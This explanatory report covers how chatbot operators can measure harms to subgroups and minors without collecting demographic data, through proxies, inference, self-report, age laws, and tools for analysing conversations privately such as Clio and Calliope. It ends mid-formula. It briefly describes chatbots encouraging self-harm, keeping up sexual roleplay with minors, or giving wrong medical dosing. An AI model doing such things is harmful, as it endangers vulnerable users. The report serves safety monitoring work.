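# Detecting harms to demographic subgroups and minors without collecting demographic data

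## What is being looked for, and what a monitor can see

Companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT monitor how people use them, partly to find harmful conversations, such as those in which the model encourages self-harm, gives wrong advice about a medicine, or keeps up a sexual roleplay with a child. The monitoring usually produces a rate, such as harmful conversations per thousand. But some harms fall mainly on one group of users, like people under 18 or speakers of a language the model handles badly, and the company often has no record of who belongs to that group. To detect these harms without collecting demographic data (age, ethnicity, gender, disability and similar traits), the company has to use other information it can observe through the service.

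Suppose a chatbot has one million users, and 5% of them, 50,000 people, belong to a group in which 4% suffer some defined harm in a given month. Among the other 950,000, the rate is 0.5%. That makes 2,000 cases inside the group and 4,750 outside it, for an overall rate of 0.675%. Members of the group face eight times the risk of other users and account for almost 30% of the cases. But a reviewer who sees only the overall rate has little reason to look further, since it would be 0.5% even if the group faced no extra risk. Tracking the overall rate over time is of limited help. If the rate inside the group doubled to 8%, the overall rate would rise only to 0.875%, a change that a new product feature or a school holiday could also produce.

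### Terms

The examples in the table use the same imaginary chatbot, where each user has one conversation and a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | A set of users who share a trait such as language, country, age band or vulnerability | The 50,000 users at higher risk |
| Disparity, or gap | The difference between the harm rate in one subgroup and the rate in another | 4% minus 0.5%, or 3.5 percentage points |
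| Proxy | An observable signal that correlates with an unrecorded trait | A phone set to Brazilian Portuguese, as a sign that its owner may be Brazilian |
| Inferred attribute | A trait that a model or rule assigns to a user who has not stated it | The label "probably under 18" on an account |
| Harm classifier | A model that labels a conversation as containing a defined harm or not | A language model with instructions to mark every conversation that encourages self-harm |
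| Sensitivity, or recall | The share of true cases that a classifier catches | 6,075 of the 6,750 harmful conversations, or 90% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that a classifier correctly leaves alone | About 983,300 of the 993,250 harmless conversations, or 99% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are true cases | 6,075 of about 16,000 flags, or 38% |
| Base rate | How common a trait or harm is in the whole population under examination | 0.675% for the harm, 5% for membership of the subgroup |

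Precision looks poor here although the classifier is fairly good, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by nearly 150 to one and even a 1% error rate on them produces many false flags. The same classifier has a precision of about 79% inside the subgroup, where the harm is common, and about 31% outside it. False flags also make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Harm is eight times as common in the subgroup as elsewhere, but the classifier flags 4.6% of conversations in the subgroup and 1.4% elsewhere, which is only about a threefold difference.

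### Why the trait is missing

Demographic data is most often missing because nobody asked for it. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2022 paper by Andrus and Villeneuve from the non-profit Partnership on AI, attributes this largely to cost and organisational risk. Legal and policy teams tend to advise against collecting sensitive data unless a law requires it, and customers may be suspicious of the question. A company that learns of discrimination and has no plan to correct it may also become liable for it. *Measuring Fairness under Unawareness via Quantification*, by Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, adds the fear of bad press and a general habit of collecting as little data as possible.

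Some users answer falsely. A child who wants the adult version of a service has a motive to enter an earlier birth year, and OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that an account can end up in the teenage version even if its holder gave a date of birth at sign-up. Adults misreport too. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a practitioner guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, notes that certain communities decline to answer or misreport disproportionately often, probably because earlier data collection harmed them.

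In some fields, the law restricts asking people for demographic information. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) describes such restrictions on American lenders and on racial statistics in France.

An operator may also hold data on a trait but choose to keep it coarse or leave it out of an analysis. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of chatbot use, drew on OpenAI's own records but kept self-reported age only in bands of five to seven years. Its sample of about 1.1 million classified conversations left out users who gave an age under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and everyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. These exclusions protect people, but they also mean that the sample can't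 be used to study minors who gave their real age, and that a minor who claimed to be 25 is counted as an adult.

Earlier surveys of algorithmic fairness research mostly assumed that the analyst knows everyone's demographic group, according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data.

### Measuring a gap, treating an account, finding a cause

"Finding the minors" can mean quite different jobs, and a method that is adequate for one may be useless or improper for another.

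Measuring a gap across a population requires only group totals, which a model can get right while misclassifying many individuals. If 200 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and a model misses 60 of them and wrongly marks 60 adults as minors, its estimate of the number of minors is exactly right. But if the operator uses the same output to decide which accounts get teenage protections, 120 people receive the wrong treatment. A harm gap is harder to estimate than a head count, because the harms of every misclassified account are counted in the wrong group. To make a model hard to reuse for labeling people, Fabris and colleagues sought methods that estimate group differences precisely but classify individuals poorly, and they report two. Dong and Wang reserve the word "imputation" for predictions that serve an audit and support conclusions only about aggregates or structures. They admit that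 this distinction by purpose is fuzzy, since a technique for estimating race that researchers built to study health disparities works just as well for targeting advertisements.

Finding out why a gap exists requires further evidence. If Portuguese conversations have more self-harm flags than English ones, Portuguese-speaking users may be in greater distress, the model may answer them worse, or the harm classifier may misread Portuguese. Andrus and Villeneuve describe how analysts fall into attributing a difference in outcomes to the group itself rather than to how institutions treat it, and they point out that often nobody has gathered the data needed to tell the two apart.

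### What the operator can see without asking

A monitor can see quite a lot. OpenAI's privacy policy for Korea, dated 1 April (OpenAI, 2026), lists the IP address, browser type and settings, device and operating system, time zone, country, dates and times of access, and the features a person uses. An IP address gives a coarse location. Browser and device settings commonly include the locale, which is the language and region that the device reports. The account record adds the date of first use, the country of registration and the payment tier, all of which Chatterji and colleagues had for each user. The text of the conversations also shows the language people write in and whatever they choose to mention.

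Each of these signals is only loosely related to the traits of interest. Heavy use at four in the afternoon could come from a schoolchild or from a nurse who works nights. A new account may belong to a new user or to an existing one who lost a password. A free account is weak evidence of youth when most people have one. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 69.7% of the 300 users who were recruited online and donated their data were on the free version. Locale may not match country for migrants, travellers and people who prefer an English interface.

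Text is by far the richest signal, which also makes it the most intrusive. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as the OpenAI one, collected complete chat histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Participants' messages describe life events, workplaces and other people, and according to the study, no automatic method reliably removes such details.

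In the logs, a user who never mentions a disability looks the same as one who has none. Bogen lists sexual orientation, gender identity and some disabilities among the traits that nobody can observe from outside, and considers attempts to guess them highly problematic even when the motive is good. An operator also cannot tell which family member is using a shared account, or what a person did after closing the window. People who gave up on the service after a bad experience are missing from later data.

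### The routes, in order of how much they reveal

Bogen sorts the available approaches by what they examine. Five concern real people: collection (asking them), observation and inference, proxies and surrogate characteristics, auxiliary datasets, and cohort discovery. Two concern how content represents people: lists of terms that refer to groups, and labels on the people a text or image depicts. Three apply to both: synthetic data, exploratory analysis of a system's design, and qualitative research. The two content approaches and synthetic data need no information about actual users. With synthetic data, for example, an auditor can send a résumé screener fictional applicants with different names and compare the results.

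For a chatbot operator it is more useful to order the routes by how much the company ends up knowing about an identifiable person.

1. No group label. The operator searches for clusters of users or conversations with unusually bad outcomes and leaves them unnamed, which is Bogen's cohort discovery. Amazon researchers did this for the Alexa voice assistant, grouping speakers by how well they expected the system to perform for them. The method can answer whether some pocket of users fares much worse than the rest, though not who they are.

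2. Coarse signals. The operator splits the harm rate by fields already in the log, such as language, country or payment tier. This answers whether the rate differs between, say, Hindi and English conversations, and where language or country is itself the trait of interest nothing more may be necessary.

3. Proxies. The arithmetic is the same, but the operator picks a signal because it correlates with something unrecorded. Twitter's researchers compared results across counties with different racial make-up, and a chatbot operator could compare people who use accessibility features with people who do not. The comparison answers whether a gap exists along the signal, and hints at one along the trait.

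4. Inference used only in aggregate. A model estimates group membership and the system releases totals alone. Meta has done this for race in the United States, with technical measures to stop individual predictions from persisting. The question it can answer is how large the gap between the groups themselves is, within margins that depend on the model's errors.

5. Inference stored per account. The label stays attached to the user, so it can answer how to treat this account, for example whether to switch on teenage protections. Stored labels tend to acquire further uses. LinkedIn infers gender and age for all its users, primarily for personalisation and advertising, and uses the results for fairness work as well.

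6. Voluntary self-report. Willing users state their own traits. This answers how large the gap is among those who replied, and it gives a standard against which to check proxies and inferences.

7. Verification. An identity document or another authoritative record settles whether one person is over 18. It has little to offer on language, distress or most disabilities, and it has no entry in the CDT classification, which deals with measurement and not with access.

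Auxiliary datasets, Bogen's remaining approach for real people, can be used at several of these points. Chatterji and colleagues used a data clean room, a closed environment for joint analysis, to match a subset of about 130,000 users with publicly available information on employment and education. Results could be released only for groups of 100 or more, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

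Whether a finding uses a proxy or makes an inference depends on how its conclusion is worded. By Bogen's test, a finding that a model disadvantages loan applicants from majority-Black zip codes uses a proxy, but it becomes an inference if the conclusion is that the model disadvantages Black applicants. It is easy to move from the first to the second without noticing. Among active ChatGPT users whose first names are typically masculine or feminine, Chatterji and colleagues found that the share with masculine names fell from about 80% shortly after launch to 48% by June 2025. In their abstract, they describe early adopters as "disproportionately male". That may be true, but the same name can suggest different genders in different languages. Dong and Wang give the example of "Juan", which is masculine in Spanish and is also the usual romanisation of a common character in Chinese women's names.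 A proxy can also hide a gap. For example, a comparison of Spanish with English conversations misses every Spanish speaker who writes to the chatbot in English.

### Asking people, and the objections to it

Self-report comes late in the list because it gives the operator accurate knowledge about a particular person, but it is not necessarily more intrusive than inference. Andrus and Villeneuve judge that it arguably carries the least privacy risk of the common methods, since the person takes part and knows that the data exists, whereas people whose traits are inferred have no say and may never find out. Asking people is also more accurate. Bogen cites healthcare research in which labels that staff assigned by observation disagreed with patients' own accounts in up to 66% of cases. That figure doesn't estimate how accurate a model reading chat logs would be, but it shows how unreliable labels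 assigned by others can be. Dong and Wang conclude from the harms of guessing gender that imputation is unjustified where a reasonable alternative exists.

When users are asked for their demographic traits, response rates are low and refusals cluster in particular communities, so a gap measured among those who answer may differ from the gap among all users. But even a small sample can be useful. Meta used a paid panel of users who stated their race to check its inference method, and the approach of Fabris and colleagues needs self-reported traits only for a small auxiliary set, which might come from a voluntary survey.

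Researchers outside the companies have used a version of this that doesn't need the operator's cooperation. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* obtained their records through the right of access in European data protection law, donated them, and filled in a survey about themselves. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used donated histories from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, with each person's age, gender and country as ground truth. Donation carries its own privacy risk. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges that a combination of life events over several years can still identify someone, even though software removed names on the participant's device before upload and participants could withdraw. Self-report works worst for minors, because a child who gave a false birth year at sign-up has much the same reason to repeat it in a survey.

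A person's own answer about their demographic group is the wrong variable when unequal treatment depends on how they are perceived. In Dong and Wang's example, a recruiter reading a résumé reacts to the name on it, whatever the applicant's gender identity. A chatbot likewise has only the user's words and whatever the system supplies about the account. If it gives poorer answers to people who write in a certain dialect, the variable to measure is the dialect in their text.

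Andrus and Villeneuve argue that collecting demographic data can harm the groups it is meant to protect. They warn that a person's label could become a basis for discrimination, reach a state agency, or serve a purpose nobody agreed to. People also withdraw when they feel watched. Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr disclosed their HIV status after news that the company had shared it with analytics firms. For whole groups, the risks include heavier surveillance of communities that are already watched too much, and categories that make some people invisible. The standard US method for inferring race from surname and address uses six census categories, so it cannot distinguish Pacific Islanders from Asian Americans, however different their circumstances.

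Their last argument is that a company that holds the data also has the power to define fairness, and can adjust a system until the chosen measure looks acceptable without improving anyone's experience. They also argue that searching for disparities may distract from whether a product should be offered at all. For example, a chatbot that harmed teenagers and adults at the same high rate would pass a disparity test.

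Andrus and Villeneuve do not oppose all collection of such data. They favour arrangements in which the people concerned decide what to record and for what purpose, such as data cooperatives or trusts run by an independent steward, though they doubt that companies will enter them without outside pressure. They also recommend small-scale and qualitative studies as another way to see how a group is treated. Most of their objections apply equally to inferred attributes, so an operator does not avoid them by inferring attributes instead of asking for them.

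## What the law requires and permits

Laws that protect minors push chatbot operators to determine, or at least estimate, their users' ages. Data-protection law, especially in the European Union, limits what operators may infer about users, and it covers traits that a model infers as well as traits that users state. European law protects ethnicity, disability and mental health more strictly than age, which reduces the conflict between these two kinds of law.

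### Sensitive traits in European law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing includes collecting, storing and analysing. The exceptions include the person's explicit consent and a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

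Age, gender, language and country are not on Article 9's list, so an operator needs no Article 9 exception to compare Hindi with English conversations or to estimate which users are under 18. It still needs a legal basis and a defined purpose, and may process only the data that purpose requires. Disability and mental illness count as health data, so a label such as "user in crisis" probably falls under Article 9.

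The Court of Justice of the European Union reads the list broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published declarations of private interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name is ordinary data, but the Court held that publishing it amounted to processing special category data because a reader can deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company intended to obtain it. On this reading, a surname or a series of questions about insulin in a chatbot's logs may be sensitive data.

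### The exception for detecting bias

A company that wants to check for ethnic discrimination needs data that Article 9 of the GDPR restricts. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, treats this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data-protection law. The EU's AI Act first addressed the problem in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, process special category data to detect and correct bias. A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so this provision was of little use to its operator.

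That changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and inserted a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.) The operator must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
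- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, with state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The operator deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

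Under the first condition, an operator should try methods that reveal less about people before it uses data on ethnicity or health. The fourth appears to prevent it from giving the data to an outside auditor, and the fifth is hard to reconcile with a permanent ethnicity label on an account. For systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require operators of these systems to look for bias.

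The European Commission proposed a looser test of simple necessity, but legislators restored "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data-protection authorities had asked for the stricter test in a joint opinion in January, National Law Review reported. A separate proposal to amend the privacy rules was still going through the legislature in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

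The AI Act does not define "bias", so it is less clear which differences in harm between groups count as bias. The term fits a difference caused by worse answers to one group more easily than a difference caused by greater distress within that group. An operator may be unable to tell which cause applies until it has examined the data it needs permission to use.

### Are proxies lawful in the EU?

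Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, examined methods that predict a missing trait, such as ethnicity from surname and address, and use the prediction to measure unfairness. Her analysis predates the Omnibus, but Article 4a keeps the strict-necessity test she discusses and now applies it to ordinary chatbots.

Lawyers disagree about whether the surname and address are sensitive data. Under the Court's broad reading they are, because they can indirectly reveal ethnicity. Some scholars fear that this reading makes far too much data sensitive, and they propose narrower tests. One test depends on the company's intention. A surname used to predict ethnicity would still count as sensitive, but an analyst who treats a proxy as a rough warning, and draws no conclusion about anyone's ethnicity, has a better case that the data isn't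 sensitive. Another test depends on how reliable the inference is, with the odd result that a model that predicts ethnicity badly would face lighter rules than one that predicts it well. The Court has set no threshold of reliability.

Papageorgiou argues that the predictions are sensitive personal data even when they are wrong, because a mistaken guess about a person's ethnicity is still information about that person. She acknowledges that this is disputable when a method produces only a group figure, such as the percentage of women in a dataset. That exception would help an operator that infers traits only in aggregate. But if its model scores each user before adding up the scores, the operator has handled individual predictions, even if it deletes them a moment later.

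If the data is sensitive, the operator has to show that using it is strictly necessary. Papageorgiou compares inferring demographic data with asking people for it directly.

Inferring sensitive data is in some ways more intrusive than collecting it directly, because inference uses more data and people have no control over what the company concludes about them. But a stolen list of surnames is harder to misuse than a stolen list of ethnicities. Papageorgiou suggests that focusing on the risk of misuse fits the purpose of the rules better, because they protect sensitive data chiefly to prevent discrimination.

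Good self-reported data gives the most accurate picture, while common proxy methods tend to overstate disparities and add systematic errors. Proxies may do better when the bias depends on how others perceive a person.

The last point is what one can reasonably demand of the company. Proxies are cheap and often use data the company already holds, which counts in their favour under an ordinary necessity test. "Strict" necessity might instead mean that the company may use sensitive data only if it could not detect the bias in any other way. Papageorgiou would also rule out unethical methods, and notes that critics compare predicting identity to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from faces.

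She reaches no general conclusion because the answer depends on the system and the method. For a chatbot operator, the obvious alternative to inference is a voluntary survey based on explicit consent. If a few thousand willing users could reveal the gap, it is hard to argue that scoring millions of others is strictly necessary. The argument for inference is stronger when too few people answer for the survey to detect a serious harm. Dong and Wang's ethical test, which rules out imputation where a reasonable alternative exists, would often lead to the same result.

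### Minors on European platforms

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. But complying with the article does not oblige a platform to process additional personal data to assess whether someone is a minor.

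Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to determine whether a user is a minor, but it does not prohibit age prediction. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines go further, recommending age verification for high-risk services such as pornography and age estimation in some other cases. Article 28 applies to services that distribute users' content to the public, so a site where people publish chatbot characters for others may qualify, but a private conversation with a chatbot probably does not.

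### Actual knowledge in American law

American law has often tied a company's duties toward minors to what the company knows. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers services directed to children under 13, and general-audience services with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from such a child. These services must notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent. COPPA does not require a general-audience service to investigate its users' ages, and it does not cover teenagers.

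California's SB 243, the companion chatbot law in force since January 2026, has a similar trigger. Its extra duties apply to "a user that the operator knows is a minor", as quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). The operator must tell these users that they are talking to an AI and remind them every three hours to take a break, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. It must also take measures against sexually explicit material. For all users, the operator must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm.

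A knowledge standard gives operators a reason not to look for minors, because finding them can increase legal exposure. Suppose that the 50,000 higher-risk users of the imaginary chatbot are minors who all claimed to be adults. An operator that never estimates age may know of no minors, and so owe SB 243's extra duties to nobody. A competitor whose age-prediction model flags 80% of them has 40,000 flagged accounts, and a court might treat each flag as knowledge that the user is a minor. The law lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119*. One violation that injured every flagged user could cost the competitor $40 million, even though the children on both services face the same danger.

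Neither law specifies how confident a prediction must be before it counts as knowledge. A group estimate carries less risk, since estimating that 5% of users are minors does not identify any of them. It could still matter under COPPA, because regulators consider evidence about a service's audience when deciding whether the service is directed to children.

California's privacy law restricts the sale of data about consumers under 16, and it treats a business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age as having actual knowledge of it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1043*. But this rule does not clearly apply to a company that never built an age-prediction model.

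### California's age signal and Adam's Law

Two further Californian laws weaken the incentive from 2027. *AB 1043*, the Digital Age Assurance Act, takes effect on 1 January that year. Whoever sets up an account on a device must enter the user's age or birth date, and developers must request a signal based on that entry when a user downloads and launches their app. The signal places the user in one of four brackets (under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, or adult), according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1856*. The law treats a developer that receives the signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores it.

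With this age signal, an app could split its harm rates by age band without having to infer users' ages. The signal is only as accurate as what someone entered when setting up the device, and it can be wrong when siblings share a tablet. An amending law bars companies from requesting a signal when no law requires them to, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1856* (2026), so an operator could not request extra signals purely for research.

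Operators still have some of the old incentive to avoid predicting users' ages. A developer must not wilfully disregard "clear and convincing" internal information that contradicts the signal, and an age-prediction model may give an operator such information. Whether a statistical prediction could ever be clear and convincing is an open question.

The second law, SB 1119, replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with much broader ones. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

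Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator of a companion chatbot must either determine each user's age, primarily through the AB 1043 signal, or give every user the protections meant for children. The default settings for children switch off memory between conversations and limit use to two hours a day. An operator that gives every user these protections may relax the settings only for users it actually knows are not children. Operators therefore now have a reason to identify adults, who otherwise cannot use the full product.

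Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, SB 1119 requires an operator that admits children to assess risks to them, including the risk of unlawful discrimination, and summarise any evaluations it has made. The operator must also publish a general description of how it identifies likely children. These duties do not include comparing live harm rates between age groups. The law restricts the use of children's data but allows use that is necessary for safety, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. This exception probably permits such a comparison. Civil penalties reach $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

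The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties begin on 1 July. As written, SB 243's duties towards known minors lapse six months before their main replacements start.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objects to AB 1043 and age checks in general. It argues that nobody should have to provide or verify their age to use the internet, because companies can leak or misuse the data and the checks threaten anonymity. The age-bracket signal reveals less than an identity document would, but the objection about anonymity still applies because every user has to supply an age.

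### App stores and other countries

Texas and Utah passed laws that place the age check in the app store and, unlike California's, require verification, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*. The Texas law was due to start in January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it on free-speech grounds in December 2025, and the state appealed. Some operators already use app-store data. To keep under-18s out of its Claude app, Anthropic uses age information that certain states require stores to share, according to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. The company cannot correct a wrong age, so users have to contact Apple or Google.

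The Children's Code from Britain's data-protection regulator gives services a choice like the one in SB 1119. They can establish users' ages with a degree of certainty that suits the risk, or apply the code's standards to everyone. The Online Safety Act is stricter about pornography and requires "highly effective" age assurance for it. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require age assurance from AI companion services that can produce sexually explicit or self-harm material.

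China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft required providers to be able to recognise minors, switch suspected minors to a special mode and offer a way to appeal. Because suspicion alone would trigger the switch, a provider would gain much less by avoiding certainty about a user's age.

### The rules and the routes they affect

| Rule | What it requires or permits | Route it affects |
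|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 9, with C-184/20 | Prohibits processing sensitive traits, even those that data reveals indirectly, unless an exception applies | Proxies, inference and self-report |
| AI Act Article 4a, formerly 10(5) | Permits sensitive data for bias detection if strictly necessary | Proxies and aggregate inference |
| Digital Services Act Article 28 | Requires platforms to protect minors, but not to process extra data to identify them | Stored inference and verification |
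| COPPA | Requires parental consent for under-13s if the service is directed to children or has actual knowledge | Stored inference, which may create knowledge |
| SB 243 | Imposes extra duties for known minors until the end of 2026 | Stored inference, which may create knowledge |
| AB 1043, with AB 1856 | Requires apps to request an age bracket from 2027 | Coarse signals |
| SB 1119 | Requires age determination from 2027, or children's protections for everyone | Coarse signals, or no group label |
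| Texas and Utah app-store laws | Require stores to verify age; a court blocked the Texas law in December 2025 | Verification |
| British Children's Code | Requires age assurance suited to the risk, or protection for everyone | Stored inference and verification, or no group label |
| Australian industry codes | Require age assurance for companion services with explicit or self-harm material | Stored inference and verification |
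| Chinese rules, as drafted | Require providers to recognise suspected minors and switch their mode | Stored inference |

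## Counting harms in conversations without identifying users

Before an operator can compare harm between groups, it has to count harms in private conversations, preferably without employees reading them. It can use a classifier to count a harm it has already defined, or use software to cluster similar conversations and then examine what each cluster contains.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", for the second, open-ended kind of search. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process, which has six main steps:

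1. Extracting features. For each conversation, Clio records attributes such as the number of turns, the language and the topic. A program can count turns, but for the topic a model answers a question such as what the user is asking for. It answers in English, in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns.
2. Embedding. Software converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
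3. Clustering. An algorithm called k-means divides the summaries into a chosen number of clusters, sometimes many thousands. Anthropic keeps the number secret because it could help abusers keep their activity too small to form a cluster.
4. Applying minimum sizes. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Summarising clusters. A model reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description. Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad to narrow.
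6. Checking for private details. A model scores each description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (no identifying detail), and Clio removes those that contain private information.

Suppose a woman in Porto has stopped eating and asks, in Portuguese, how to tell her sister Ana. The summary of her conversation might read "The user asked for advice on telling a relative about an eating problem." An analyst would see only the title and size of the cluster containing that summary, and figures such as the share of the cluster's conversations in Portuguese. If Portuguese makes up 3% of all conversations but 9% of that cluster, it is three times as common there as expected. Tamkin and colleagues used such ratios to find that elder care comes up unusually often in Japanese and Chinese conversations.

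The same steps remove information about other groups. The English summary no longer contains the user's dialect, and the language label is deliberately broad, so Tripolitanian Arabic is labeled "Arabic". Clio, as Anthropic described it in 2024, also did not support analysis by geography.

### How well it works

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set, which covered harmful subjects such as drug manufacturing. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write realistic examples.

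The results by language cover only the harmless set, so they do not show that Clio recognises harmful topics equally well in every language. Claude also wrote the conversations it sorted, which may make them easier to sort than real ones with slang and spelling mistakes. Anthropic's reviewers did check 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some requests out.

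To test privacy, Anthropic ran its automated checker on 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

### Later systems

Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to give formal privacy guarantees for a system that produces written descriptions. Later researchers tried to provide them. *Urania* (2025) added differential privacy to a similar clustering method. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result barely depends on any one person's data. *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, dropped both embedding and clustering.

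In Calliope, a model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. Software counts how many conversations have each keyword, adds random noise to the counts, and drops keywords whose noisy counts fall below a threshold. A model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords and assigns each conversation to one of them. The operator can publish the approximate size of each topic, but not which conversations belong to it.

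In tests on several datasets, Calliope produced better topics and descriptions than Urania, especially under strict privacy settings, though the two did about equally well on measures of the grouping alone. The strictest settings might leave no keywords, and the model then has to invent topics from general knowledge. Even at looser settings, a harm that only a small community describes in its own words is likely to drop out at the keyword stage, and conversations about it would end up in a broader topic or a leftover category.

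### Clustering or a fixed classifier

Clustering is most useful when the operator does not know what to look for. Anthropic ran Clio after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 American elections. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam. None of their individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that checks one conversation at a time would probably have missed the network.

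But the size of a cluster is a poor measure of how common a harm is. Several clusters may describe the same behaviour, and their boundaries can change from one run to the next. Clusters based on users' requests also contain little about the quality of the answers. If a chatbot gave wrong insulin doses more often in Hindi than in English, the request summaries could look identical in both languages. The analyst would have to ask the model whether each reply contained a dangerous error, which is in effect using it as a harm classifier. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio is not useful for rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

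A fixed classifier applies one definition to every conversation, so it is better for tracking a known harm over time or comparing its rate between groups. It misses harms nobody thought to define, and it can create a false gap between groups if it makes more mistakes in one language than in another.

An operator can also use clustering to check its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. However, the classifiers often flagged harmless content, including Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics and requests for help with a CV. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of the conversations in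 a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.

The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss. Claude's ratings did match human rankings well on a sample of 200 conversations, with a correlation of 0.84.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI took the fixed-definition approach in October 2025, when it published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The figures in the table come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025).

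| Sign of distress | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15%, counting explicit signs of potential planning or intent | 0.05%, counting explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two user figures correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

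OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and then estimated how often these signs appear in real use. OpenAI's post does not give the sample size, the detection system's sensitivity or specificity, or a margin of error. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the true cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

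The reason is that almost everyone in the sample is a potential false positive. The share of users a classifier flags is:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

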